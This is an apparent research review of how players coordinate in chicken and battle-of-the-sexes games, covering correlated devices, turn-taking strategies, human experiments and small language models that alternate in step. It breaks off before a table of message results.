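Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested how well people can work out a signal's meaning for themselves. Participants played Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. If both chose X, player 1 got 9 and player 2 got 3. If both chose Y, the payoffs were reversed, and if their choices differed, they got nothing. If both players follow a fair coin that picks X or Y for them, each gets 6 on average, compared with 2.25 if they randomise separately.

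In the experiment, 214 students in Hong Kong each played 60 rounds. In one version, a computer showed both players the same random letter, X or Y, before each round. In another it showed them @ or #, and in a third it showed nothing. The instructions never called the message a recommendation or suggested using it. In theory, letters and symbols should work equally well, because players can use either to decide which equilibrium to choose.

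When partners changed from round to round, pairs coordinated 91.1% of the time with letters, 58.0% with symbols and 54.8% with no message. The difference between symbols and no message was not statistically significant. With letters, coordination reached 99.3% in the last ten rounds, and all nine groups took X to mean "choose X". Of the nine groups with symbols, three came to read @ as X, two as Y, and four never settled on a meaning. Either reading works equally well if everyone shares it, so the payoffs gave players no reason to prefer one.

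When players kept the same partner throughout, they coordinated between 86% and 92% of the time with or without a message, often by taking turns.

The near-perfect coordination with letters was also partly due to the game, Battle of the Sexes, which has no outcome like mutual yielding, in which both players do fairly well. Anbarcı and colleagues cite earlier work in which recommendations were less effective when the game had a cooperative outcome that the device never recommended. A coin toss in Game 1 would face this problem.

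### Designing the device

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024), 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, designed devices that recommended actions to two computer programs, which the experimenters called robots. Each student set the probabilities of the recommendations by colouring the two halves of 24 balls red or blue. The computer would then draw a ball at random and give each robot one half, whose colour was its recommended action. The robots were programmed to follow a recommendation only if, given the device's design, obeying was at least as good as disobeying.

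Each student had five attempts at each of five games, two of which were versions of chicken. A device earned nothing if the robots rejected any of its recommendations. Otherwise it earned the average payoff of the worse-off robot, which rewarded designs that were both fair and efficient. The students' pay depended on their best attempt in one randomly chosen game, so they could try a bolder design without losing earlier earnings.

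| | First chicken game | Second chicken game |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 5 each | 5 each |
| Exactly one yields | 6 and 1 | 6 and 2 |
| Crash | 0 each | 0 each |
| Best fair device: chance that both yield | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average payoff from that device | 4 | 4.5 |
| Students who found it | 18% | 30% |
| Students whose final device was some correlated equilibrium | 93% | 96% |

The second game has the same temptation to go straight and the same loss from crashing as Game 1, so its best device uses the same probabilities.

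In both chicken games, the students' most common first design told both robots to yield every time, and the robots rejected it. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the students had learned not to recommend mutual yielding too often, but few had worked out exactly how often the robots would accept it. Most now recommended it too rarely, and many settled on an ordinary coin toss, which never recommends mutual yielding. In Battle of the Sexes, where a coin toss is the best fair device, 79% of students found it.

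Players may also coordinate without a designer. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, had people play chicken repeatedly with no signal. When subjects knew little about the game but could see what each action would have earned them, average play came close to one player always going straight and the other always yielding. With fuller information about payoffs and the opponent's actions, some pairs yielded together. Players can therefore learn to coordinate from experience, but this doesn't reliably lead to a fair way of choosing who yields.

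### Opponents that are certain to obey

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) reports the experiment closest to the case of readable programs. Its version of chicken paid 39 each if both players yielded and 3 each in a crash. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. The device recommended mutual yielding a quarter of the time and otherwise picked one player to yield. A player told to yield would average 21 points by either obeying or disobeying, even if the other player was certain to obey. The same indifference makes the best symmetric device for Game 1 fragile.

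Subjects playing against other people followed the recommendations roughly 80% of the time and were reluctant to follow some of them. When they played against robots that always obeyed, the recommendations worked as intended. This was also true when another person received the robot's earnings, so the improvement did not come from having no one to envy. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects disobeyed recommendations when playing against people because they were unsure what those people would do, not because of social preferences. Duffy and Feltovich draw a less definite conclusion from the same results, that uncertainty, social preferences and mistakes all play some part.

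A program with readable code can give its opponent the same assurance that a robot does, which should remove much of the disobedience caused by doubt. Readable code won't help if the other program's designer resents losing, or if the two programs attach opposite meanings to the same signal. Reading the code would reveal such a mismatch, but one of the designers would still have to change their program.

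People may also refuse to adopt a device that would benefit them. Friedman and colleagues describe an experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta in which players could bind themselves to a device before hearing its recommendation. If both players had done so, both would have earned more on average than in the game's Nash equilibrium. Few players bound themselves, and their number fell over time.

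A bad device could be harder to abandon if programs are certain to obey it. The Pittsburgh subjects mostly ignored the wasteful device, but two programs certain to follow it would crash one time in five. Certain obedience would not fix the over-generous device either. If a program yields whenever the device recommends it, whatever its opponent's code, the opponent has a reason to go straight.

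## Taking turns without prior agreement

Players who meet repeatedly can decide who yields by taking turns, without a coin or a mediator. If one of them went straight last time, the other can go straight next time, and over many rounds they get roughly equal shares. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) cites a prediction from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions* that players of a related game would come to alternate after "some preliminary jockeying". The hard part is settling who goes first. In Game 2, alternating earns the pair 10 points a round whoever starts, but each player would like to start with the 8, so unless they have already agreed on the order, the opening round is itself a game of chicken.

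### Randomise, then copy

Lau and Mui propose a strategy that needs no communication, no labels for the players and no signal that both can see.

1. In the first round, each player makes a private random draw and goes straight with probability *p*.
2. If both took the same action, they draw again in the next round.
3. Once their actions differ, each player copies what the other did in the round before. The player who yielded now goes straight, and the player who went straight now yields.
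4. If anyone breaks the alternation, both return to drawing at random.

The players might crash in round 1 and both yield in round 2, and then only player 2 might go straight in round 3. After that they take turns, with player 1 going straight in round 4, player 2 in round 5, and so on.

The players see each other's actions but not each other's random draws. They can tell when one of them has broken the alternation because their actions then match, and they either crash or both yield. Two copies of the same program can use the strategy if each has its own random numbers. Programs that meet only once have no past rounds to copy, but they can simulate some.

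### What a turn is worth

Let δ be the discount factor. Let *G* be the total value, now and later, of being about to take a good turn, and *B* the value of being about to take a bad one. As before, *h* is the payoff for going straight against a player who yields, and *l* the payoff for yielding to one who goes straight. Each good turn leads to a bad one and the reverse, so

*G* = *h* + δ*B* = (*h* + δ*l*)/(1 − δ²)

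*B* = *l* + δ*G* = (*l* + δ*h*)/(1 − δ²).

In Game 2 with a discount factor of 0.9, *G* is 9.8/0.19, about 51.6, and *B* is 9.2/0.19, about 48.4. They sum to 100, the discounted value of 10 points a round forever.

Let *R* be the value of entering a round of random draws. A crash pays *t* and leads to another such round, so it is worth *t* + δ*R* in all. Mutual yielding is worth *s* + δ*R*. As in the one-shot mixed equilibrium, both actions must be worth the same on average:

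*R* = *p*(*t* + δ*R*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *pB* + (1 − *p*)(*s* + δ*R*).

Lau and Mui reduce these conditions to a quadratic equation, *ap*² + *bp* + *c* = 0, in which

*a* = δ[(1 + δ)(*t* − *s*) − (*h* − *l*)]

*b* = (1 − δ²)*t* + (1 + δ)²*s* − *h* − (1 + 2δ)*l*

*c* = *h* + δ*l* − (1 + δ)*s*.

In chicken, *a* is always negative, and the solution is *p* = [−*b* − √(*b*² − 4*ac*)]/(2*a*). Lau and Mui prove that exactly one value of *p* works and that both players must use it. For Game 2, *a* = −12.24, *b* = 0.84 and *c* = 2.2, which gives *p* = 0.46 and *R* = 47.5.

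The next table shows the opening round of this repeated game, with the value of later play included.

| Opening round of repeated Game 2 | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 46.8, 46.8 | 48.4, 51.6 |
| Go straight | 51.6, 48.4 | 42.8, 42.8 |

This is still a game of chicken, but a milder one. The temptation to go straight is 4.8 and the loss from crashing is 5.6, compared with 4 and 2 in a single round of Game 2. The player who yields first gets the next good turn, so winning the first turn matters less. A crash does more harm because it also delays the alternation. Each player therefore goes straight 46% of the time instead of 67%.

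In each random round, the players choose different actions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the expected number of rounds until they first differ is 1/[2*p*(1 − *p*)]. In Game 2 this is 2.01 rounds, including the one in which they differ, so the players lose about one round on average. In the first round, they crash 21% of the time and both yield 29% of the time.

The value of 47.5 compares with 26.7 for playing the one-shot mixed equilibrium in every round and 50 for tossing a public coin in every round. Having no coin and no agreement therefore lowers the value by about 5%. This loss shrinks as the players become more patient, because a slow start then matters less.

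| Discount factor | Chance of going straight while randomising | Average rounds until actions differ | Value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 2.01 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 2.02 | 4.97 |

Lau and Mui show that in chicken, a bigger difference between the good and the bad turn can shorten the time players take to start taking turns. Suppose that in Game 2, still with a discount factor of 0.9, the payoffs from the good and bad turns were 7 and 3 instead of 8 and 2. While randomising, the players would go straight 40% of the time, and they would need 2.08 rounds on average to choose different actions. If the payoffs were 9 and 1 rather than 7 and 3, they would go straight 51% of the time and need 2.00 rounds, because their actions differ most often when each goes straight about half the time. The value to each player would still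 fall from 47.8 to 47.2, because more of the lost rounds would be crashes.

### Why nobody skips a bad turn

A player who breaks the alternation sends both players back to random draws. Keeping to it is better if

*G* > *s* + δ*R* at a good turn, and *B* > *t* + δ*R* at a bad turn.

In the Game 2 example, the first condition compares 51.6 with 46.8, and the second compares 48.4 with 42.8. A player seems most likely to deviate on a bad turn, and the condition for that turn can also be written as (*l* − *t*) + δ(*G* − *R*) > 0. In chicken both terms are positive, because yielding gives a higher payoff than crashing in the current round and also brings a good turn in the next one. Lau and Mui therefore find that the strategy is an equilibrium at any discount factor between 0 and 1, even after a defection, so the players don't need to be patient.

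Patience does matter if a crash is better than yielding alone, so that *t* exceeds *l*. Going straight is then the better action whatever the other player does, and a player who yields makes a sacrifice now for the sake of a good turn later. Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma are like this, with the two players earning most in total when they take turns exploiting each other. Lau and Mui prove that turn-taking is then an equilibrium only if the discount factor is above

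(*t* − *l*)/(*h* − *t*).

The threshold exists because *p* must rise to keep less patient players from defecting, but it cannot exceed 1. At *p* = 1, the harshest punishment possible with random draws, defection leads to endless crashes worth *t*/(1 − δ). Setting *B* equal to this gives *l* + δ*h* = (1 + δ)*t*, and solving for δ gives the threshold.

If a crash in Game 2 were worth 3 instead of 0, the threshold would be only 0.2. In a harder example from Lau and Mui, a good turn is worth 6, a bad turn is worth −1, and each player gets 2 when both go straight, so the threshold is 0.75. Players with a discount factor of 0.7 would refuse their bad turns, however harshly they planned to punish each other.

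The theory does not cover Game 1, where alternation averages 4.5 points a round and mutual yielding 6. When the game is repeated, players can sustain mutual yielding by threatening to play the one-shot mixed equilibrium forever after any defection. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who keeps yielding then earns a discounted total of 60. A player who defects earns 7 once and 4.67 a round afterwards, for a discounted total of 49. The threat deters defection if the discount factor is at least 3/7. Sufficiently patient players of Game 1 can therefore earn 6 points a round, more than in any correlated equilibrium of a single round.

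### A player who always goes straight

An equilibrium does not protect a turn-taker whose opponent departs from it anyway. Suppose a stubborn player goes straight in every round of Game 2 against a turn-taker who uses the strategy above.

The players crash until the turn-taker's random draw comes up "yield", at which point the stubborn player earns 8. The turn-taker now expects a good turn and goes straight, but so does the stubborn player, and they crash again. This counts as a defection, so the turn-taker returns to random draws. If *X* is the total value to the stubborn player,

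*X* = *p*δ*X* + (1 − *p*)(8 + δ²*X*),

which gives 29.1. The turn-taker earns 2 whenever the stubborn player earns 8, and so gets a quarter as much, or 7.3. In the long run they crash in about 65% of rounds.

A stubborn player therefore earns 18 points less than the 47.5 it would get by taking turns, but the turn-taker it faces earns 40 less. The turn-taker could have earned 20 by always yielding. A strategy that deters stubbornness well can therefore do badly against a player that is stubborn anyway.

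Lau and Mui consider two other responses to defection, in which the players either switch permanently to the one-shot mixed equilibrium or restart the alternation with the defector's bad turn. Neither response changes the value of 47.5 when both players take turns, because neither player defects. The results are very different against a stubborn player in Game 2.

| Turn-taker's response to a defection | Stubborn player earns | Turn-taker earns |
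|---|---|---|
| Return to random draws | 29.1 | 7.3 |
| Play the one-shot mixed equilibrium forever | 27.3 | 6.8 |
| Restart with the defector's bad turn | 7.4 | 1.8 |

Restarting with the defector's bad turn leads to a crash in every later round against a stubborn player, who never takes that turn while the turn-taker keeps going straight. This happens even though the rule looks the most reasonable, since defectors only have to take the turn they skipped.

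Stubbornness earns more than taking turns if enough opponents yield. A stubborn player earns 80 against an opponent that always yields. Suppose a fraction *r* of opponents yield to stubborn players and take turns with everyone else, while the rest always follow the turn-taking strategy. Stubbornness then earns 80*r* + 29.1(1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 47.5 if *r* is above 36%. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, report a similar weakness in a learning rule they had designed earlier for agents sharing resources such as wireless channels. A selfish agent could use a channel all the time and force every other agent to yield.

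The mere possibility that a player is stubborn can have the same effect. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1992) studies games in which one player's preferred commitment holds the other to the minimax payoff. Chicken is such a game, because a player whose opponent always goes straight gets 2 at best. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that player 1 is bound to go straight in every round of Game 2. Schmidt's result implies that a patient enough player 1 will average close to 8 a round in any Nash equilibrium, even if player 1 is actually free to yield. Player 2 gives in because finding out whether player 1 is bound would take too many crashes. *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* reaches a similar conclusion when the two players are equally patient. These results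 assume that only player 1 might be bound, and they cast doubt on turn-taking wherever one side has such a reputation and the other does not.

### When the commitment can be read

Programs that can read each other need not rely on reputation. A program that is free to yield can't bluff by posing as one that always goes straight, but a program that really does always go straight can prove it before the first round.

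This saves the other side from having to find out through crashes. A designer who reads a stubborn program and can still choose a reply does best to yield in every round, which earns 20 instead of 7.3. But the stubborn program then earns 80, so both designers are tempted to write one, just as they are in a single round.

A program could instead take turns with programs that take turns, and use a fallback action against stubborn ones. The fallback can lose fewer points than the turn-taking strategy's own response. If the program yields to a stubborn opponent at random in 59% of rounds, the opponent earns 47.2, slightly less than it would by taking turns. The program earns 11.8, which is about the most it can get without making stubbornness the better choice for its opponent. This is still about 8 points less than it would earn by yielding every time, and the threat is credible only if the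 program carries it out.

A more modest commitment can help both players. A program could visibly commit to going straight until the other yields once, and then alternating. A designer who reads it can yield in the first round and earn 48.4, more than the 47.5 from starting with random draws. The committed program earns 51.6. But if both programs made this commitment, they would both go straight and crash in every round.

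Reading a random draw would also help, as long as only one side can do it. A program that sees the other's draw before acting can always take the opposite action, so alternation starts at once. In Game 2, the program that reads the draw would earn 50.1 on average and the other 49.9. In Game 1, by contrast, when one player can see both private recommendations, the player who is seen loses. If each program tries to base its action on the other's, neither has a fixed action for the other to read.

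### The advantage of going first

Even when both players alternate perfectly, the one who has the first good turn stays ahead. The difference in value is

*G* − *B* = (*h* − *l*)/(1 + δ),

or 3.16 points in the Game 2 example. The player who starts is 6 points ahead after an odd number of rounds, before discounting, and level after an even number. If the discount factor represents the chance that another round will follow, the game ends after an odd number of rounds 53% of the time. The first player then keeps the lead, and the other never gets a matching turn.

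The formula assumes that a player gets only the payoff from a good turn. Lau and Mui point out that a player might also use the turn to change the game, for instance as chair of a department or an international committee. Players may then refuse to go second, since they can't be sure their turn will come.

The size of the advantage also affects how hard the players fight at the start. For example, they could let whoever first goes straight alone keep going straight forever, which Cigler and Faltings, following the economist V. Bhaskar, call the bourgeois convention. Under it, the first success in Game 2 is worth 80 to the winner and 20 to the loser. Each player then goes straight 97% of the time while randomising, and they take about 16 rounds to settle who wins. They each earn 20.1 on average, which is hardly more than a player who yields from the start and less than the 26.7 from playing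 the one-shot mixed equilibrium in every round.

Long turns have a milder version of the same problem. Lau and Mui prove that players in the battle of the sexes get more from alternating every round than from taking equal turns of several rounds each. In Game 2, turns of two rounds each would double the advantage of going first to 6.3 points and lower the value to each player from 47.5 to 46.4.

### Bhaskar's rule: the next turn goes to whoever is behind

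*Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) shows that if two players must use the same strategy in a game such as hawk-dove, the equilibria with the highest payoffs are egalitarian, meaning they equalise the two players' payoffs as far as possible once the players' actions have differed.

One way to do this is to keep a running total of each player's discounted payoffs. After the first round in which the players' actions differ, the player who is behind gets the good turns until their total overtakes the other's, and then they switch. In Game 2 with a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 might begin with 8 points and player 2 with 2. Player 2's first good turn is worth nine-tenths as much as player 1's, so it doesn't quite close the gap, and player 2 gets another. The first eight good turns go to players 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2.

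| What happens after the actions first differ in Game 2 | Chance of going straight while randomising | Average rounds until actions differ | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps going straight | 0.97 | 16 | 20.1 |
| They alternate in turns of two rounds | 0.59 | 2.1 | 46.4 |
| They alternate every round | 0.46 | 2.0 | 47.5 |
| The player who is behind gets the next good turn | 0.29 | 2.4 | 48.0 |

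Bhaskar's rule gives the players the highest payoff even though they take longer to reach a round in which their actions differ. Both roles are now worth 50, so neither player minds who wins that round, and each wants only to reach it while losing as little as possible. Yielding loses less than crashing, because the payoff is 4 when both yield and 0 when they crash. The players therefore crash in only 8% of random rounds, compared with 21% under simple alternation. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, had already found this pattern in chicken played twice, where the more equal rule is better for the players even if it makes them less likely to act differently in the first round.

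The improvement over simple alternation is only half a point, and the rule is harder to follow. Both players have to calculate the same running totals, which requires the same discount factor. Suppose player 1 uses 0.9 and player 2 uses 0.75. They agree on the first six turns. On the seventh, each player calculates that it is the one behind, so both go straight and crash. Two programs could avoid this if their code included an agreed discount factor, but that would be a prior agreement.

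Other rules also make the totals equal. Bhaskar shows that if the discount factor is at most 1/2, the single best rule is for the player who wins the first round to yield in all later ones. Later rounds are then worth so little that it takes all of them to make up for the first. Above 1/2, infinitely many sequences of turns equalise the payoffs exactly, and the players have to agree on one of them.

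Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, looked for an obvious choice among turn-taking sequences in games where players earn nothing unless they choose different actions. When players are very patient, giving each good turn to whoever is behind produces a fixed order known as the Thue–Morse sequence. Each step in building it adds a copy of the list with the players swapped, so 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1, which becomes 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, and so on. Because the order is fixed, players can follow it without knowing each other's discount factors.

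Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2010), in *Symmetric players in repeated games*, calculated the first player's remaining advantage, which in this report's notation is (*h* − *l*)(1 − δ)(1 − δ²)(1 − δ⁴)(1 − δ⁸)…, with the exponent doubling each time. In Game 2 with a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 0.02 points, compared with 3.16 under simple alternation. However, the players have to keep count of the rounds, and no program with a finite number of internal states can follow the sequence forever. Kuzmics and colleagues identify plain rotation as the simplest rule that is still efficient for very patient players. People in laboratory games also tend to alternate round by round.

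### A coin for the first turn

A public coin can remove the first player's advantage more simply. If the coin decides who gets the first good turn and the players then alternate, each expects (51.6 + 48.4)/2 = 50 points in Game 2. The coin also replaces the random draws, so the players avoid the crashes and lost rounds at the start.

Tossing a coin before every round would also give each player 50 points on average, but the totals would depend more on luck. The difference between them would have a standard deviation of 13.8 points. With a single toss followed by alternation, the difference is always 3.16 points. A single toss also gives a dishonest player only one chance to cheat. A player who rigs it gains 1.6 points compared with a fair toss, while one who rigs every toss gains 30.

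Identical programs without labels can't use the coin in this way until their actions have differed. After that, its outcomes can be assigned to "the one who went straight" and "the one who yielded". The one who went straight is by then 6 points ahead. One good turn for the other player is too few to make up for this and two in a row are slightly too many, but a weighted coin toss between the two can balance the roles. In Game 2, the player who yielded should get one good turn with probability 38% and two in a row with probability 62%, after which the players alternate every round. Both roles are then worth 50 before the toss, and each player's value at the start is 48.0, the same as under Bhaskar's rule.

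## Turn-taking by people and by language models

People who keep the same partner often end up taking turns. In some experiments they start by choosing more or less at random, as assumed in the theory that players randomise until their actions differ. In others, one player yields first and waits for the other to return the favour. Some language models also alternate almost perfectly, but two copies playing each other usually yield in the same rounds, so they crash in every other round.

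### How often people take turns

Turn-taking is very common in games where two players earn nothing unless they choose different actions. When Kuzmics and colleagues had people play such games repeatedly, the players almost always reached nearly equal totals by simple rotation, even in groups of three. Until their actions first differed, they chose each option almost equally often. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, found turn-taking in 93% of these two-player games. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, found it in more than 80%.

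*Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1996) studied Chicken itself. According to *The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025), exactly one of the two players in that experiment yielded in more than 68% of cases, and many pairs took turns. If the players had each yielded at random, independently and with the same probability, exactly one would have yielded at most half the time. The experiment included non-binding talk between the players, which may have helped.

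Heinrich and colleagues found much less turn-taking in their own game, in which two cars meet where the road narrows. If one driver waits, that driver gets 10 points and the other gets 20. If both drive on, they have to slow down and get 10 each, and if both wait, they get nothing. At the University of Hamburg, 24 pairs played it for ten rounds. Only seven pairs took turns for even two rounds in a row, and in eight pairs both players drove on every time. Among players who met a new partner each round, 4 of 24 groups produced such a sequence by chance. The fixed pairs earned a combined 22.0 points a round and the changing pairs 21.9, out of a possible 30.

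The payoffs help explain this. A driver who expects the other to drive on gets 10 points either way, so they gain nothing by waiting. Waiting is also risky, because the other driver might wait too. In a quarter of the fixed pairs, both drivers waited in the same round at least once. In chicken, by contrast, a player who expects the other to go straight does better by yielding, even if the favour is never returned.

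Heinrich and colleagues conclude that this kind of courtesy needs explicit rules. However, their players had only ten rounds and no earlier partners to learn from, and both can make a large difference.

### Teaching by yielding first

Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied how turn-taking spreads from one pair to another. In their game, two fishermen each choose between a good spot and a bad one, and they share the fish if they choose the same spot. Going to the bad spot is like yielding. Unlike in chicken, yielding is always a sacrifice, because half the fish at the good spot are worth more than all the fish at the bad one. Yielding therefore makes sense only if the other player will yield later.

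The subjects were 192 students at the University of Hong Kong, who each played seven matches against different partners. After every round, a ten-sided die ended the match with probability 1/10, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. Turn-taking could be an equilibrium in both versions of the game, because 0.9 is above Lau and Mui's threshold of 1/7 for the low-conflict version and 2/3 for the high-conflict version. The percentages in the table are for matches that lasted more than four rounds.

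| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 49 each | 60 each |
| Exactly one yields | 42 and 98 | 20 and 120 |
| Both yield | 21 each | 10 each |
| Average from taking turns | 70 each | 70 each |
| Cost of yielding to a player who goes straight | 7 | 40 |
| Pairs that took turns | 40% | 19% |
| – neither player had done so before | 20% | 7% |
| – one player had done so before | 28% | 24% |
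| – both players had done so before | 100% | 100% |

Experience mattered more than the payoffs. Between the first match and the last two, the share of pairs taking turns rose from 18% to 52% in the low-conflict game and from 4% to 24% in the high-conflict game. Pairs that had started taking turns almost never stopped.

Typically, one player yielded in the first round and the other yielded in the second. Cason and colleagues call the player who starts the alternation a teacher. In 42 cases, only one member of a turn-taking pair had taken turns before, and that player was the teacher in 29 of them. Some partners learned slowly. In one match, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner kept going straight. The partner began to yield only after the teacher had apparently given up.

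In the low-conflict game, successful teachers averaged 65.3 points a round over the whole match, and their partners averaged 68. Unsuccessful teachers averaged 48.3, just under the 49 they would have earned if both players had always gone straight. Teaching needed to work only 4% of the time to be worthwhile, and it worked 48%. In the high-conflict game, unsuccessful teachers averaged 54.2 instead of the 60 they would have earned that way. Teaching needed to work 51% of the time to be worthwhile, but it worked only 32%.

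A player with a patient teacher could gain points for a while by pretending not to understand. Few experienced players seem to have tried this, since nearly all of them yielded at least once in their longer matches. Players who never yielded also did not score higher on average. In the low-conflict game they averaged 56 points a round, compared with 63 for experienced players who did yield, and in the high-conflict game both groups averaged 63.

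Yielding first settles the order only if the other player doesn't also yield. When both players had experience of turn-taking, both yielded in more than 16% of first rounds, compared with less than 1% of all rounds in the experiment. Most of the pairs that did this still went on to take turns.

Cason and colleagues compared these results with Lau and Mui's strategy, in which players randomise until their actions differ. The strategy correctly predicts more turn-taking in the low-conflict game, but it predicts too much in the early matches and too little between experienced players, because it doesn't account for what people learn from earlier partners.

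Teaching the other player to take turns should require less sacrifice in chicken, where a player loses nothing by yielding to someone who goes straight. But the other player has more reason to refuse to learn, because a player who refuses to yield does well against someone who keeps yielding.

### Rules that compete with turn-taking

Taking turns ignores how much each player wants a particular turn. In *Which Way to Cooperate*, Kaplan and Ruffle (2011) tested it against a rule that accounts for this. In every round, each player privately received a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned that number, and a player who stayed out earned nothing. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number. Staying out is like yielding, but, as in the fishing game, entering always earned a player more in that round.

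The players could take turns entering, which would earn a pair an average of 3 points a round. Alternatively, each could enter only with a 3, 4 or 5. This cutoff rule earns the pair an average of 2.88 points a round, although both enter 36% of the time and both stay out 16% of the time. A player can adopt it without knowing what the other will do, and gives up only the rounds that are worth least to that player.

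At Ben-Gurion University, 62 pairs played this game for 80 rounds. In half of the pairs, players saw each other's numbers after every round, and in the other half they never did. Only three pairs settled into taking turns. The cutoff rule best described about 62% of the players who saw each other's numbers and 39% of those who didn't. A few players began by alternating but gave up when their partners did not respond.

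Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, so that all turns were worth nearly the same. Taking turns now earned a pair an average of 103 points a round, while the best cutoff rule earned 77. Among new subjects, alternation best described the play of 73% of those who saw each other's numbers and 64% of those who didn't. Seeing the numbers helped pairs start sooner. A player who stayed out with a 105 and then entered with a 101 was clearly not using a cutoff, so the partner could work out that this was an offer to take turns.

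Players stayed out about 40% of the time for most of the game, but only 5% to 7% of the time in the last round, when nobody could return the favour.

Chicken has the same payoffs for both players, so they earn equal amounts if they take equal turns. Romero and Zhang made the payoffs unequal in a battle of the sexes played by 144 people at the University of Arizona. In one version, player 1 earned 20 points from their preferred outcome and player 2 earned 10 from theirs. Each got nothing from the other's preferred outcome, and both lost a point if they failed to coordinate. Alternating would give them averages of 10 and 5 points a round. To earn equal amounts, they would have to choose player 2's preferred outcome twice as often as player 1's, which would give each an average of 6.67 points a round.

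When payoffs were unequal in this way, pairs coordinated in less than half of cases. Players who had started with a very unequal game were more likely to equalise their earnings, while those who had started with an equal game were more likely to keep alternating.

### Language models that alternate in step

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata and co-authors had language models play a repeated battle of the sexes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round, whereas people typically come to take turns. Two players who both always chose their own preferred option would never coordinate, and in chicken they would crash every time.

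In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found almost the opposite behaviour in two much smaller models. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a game without knowing how many there would be. The prompts described the game in one of six settings, such as business or international relations. Each copy saw the payoffs and both copies' earlier moves.

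These results come from an older OpenAI model and four small ones, and they may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), whose games include chicken, found that cooperation varies between providers and between model generations.

Lorè and colleagues' experiment included Snowdrift, a game with the payoff order of chicken. Each player gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players' total is 6 whether one or both yield, so the game lies on the border between the types of Game 1 and Game 2.

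Without messages, both players switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. In 88.2% of these Qwen pairs and 79.7% of these Granite pairs, the players switched in step, both yielding in one round and both going straight in the next, which looks like turn-taking only if one watches a single player. Only the other 69 Qwen pairs and 107 Granite pairs took turns throughout.

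| Way of playing Snowdrift | One round | Next round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alternate in step | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1.5 each |
| They take turns | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3 each |
| Both always yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 each |

Over ten rounds, a pair that alternates in step crashes five times, and each player earns 15 points instead of 30. The players would do slightly better by randomising separately at the equilibrium rate, which earns each of them 1.67 points a round instead of 1.5. In Game 1, alternating in step would earn each player 3 points a round, compared with 4.5 from taking turns. In Game 2, it would earn each player 2 points a round instead of 5, which is no more than a player gets by always yielding to an opponent who always goes straight.

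Either player could break this pattern by repeating an action once. If both have just yielded and are about to crash, a player who yields again earns 1 instead of 0. If both have just crashed and are about to yield, a player who goes straight again earns 5 instead of 3. If both then continue to alternate, they will be taking turns. Yet most of the alternating pairs stayed in step for all ten rounds.

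Gemma and Falcon switched less often and earned more because they mostly yielded. They averaged 2.64 and 2.81 points a round in Snowdrift, compared with 1.70 for Qwen and 1.84 for Granite.

### An alternating habit and an agreed order

A player can alternate out of habit, without paying attention to the other player. The rule "do the opposite of what I did last time" makes a player yield every other round, and its first action determines which rounds those are. Two players who follow this rule take turns only if they happen to start with different actions. If they start with the same action, they choose the same action in every round. Two copies of one model with much the same prompt are likely to start with the same action. If each had chosen its first action by a fair coin toss, only half of the alternating pairs would have matched in this way.

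To take turns reliably, players need to settle who goes first and notice when they have failed to do so. The people in Cason and colleagues' experiment did this by looking to earlier rounds. After one player yielded, the other yielded in the next round. In 61 of the matches that led to turn-taking, both players began to alternate at the same time, and in 57 of these, one started by yielding and the other by going straight.

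A simple version of Lau and Mui's strategy would fix the models' rule. If the players each chose actions by tossing a private fair coin until their actions differed, and then alternated, each would average about 28.5 points over ten rounds of Snowdrift, almost the full 30.

Qwen and Granite also alternated in Harmony, which is further evidence that they were following a habit. In that game, one action is better for a player whatever the other does, and both players would have earned the maximum of 5 in every round by sticking to it. Instead, both switched after every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs. Lorè and colleagues also rule out that the players who switched in step were copying each other's last move, because two copiers who start with the same action keep repeating it, and two who start with different actions take turns. A tendency not to repeat the last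 answer would explain the pattern, but testing this would require varying how the prompt presents earlier rounds.

### What one-sentence messages changed

In half of the games, each model sent the other a one-sentence message before every round, and neither had to keep to what it said. The next table shows the results for Snowdrift.

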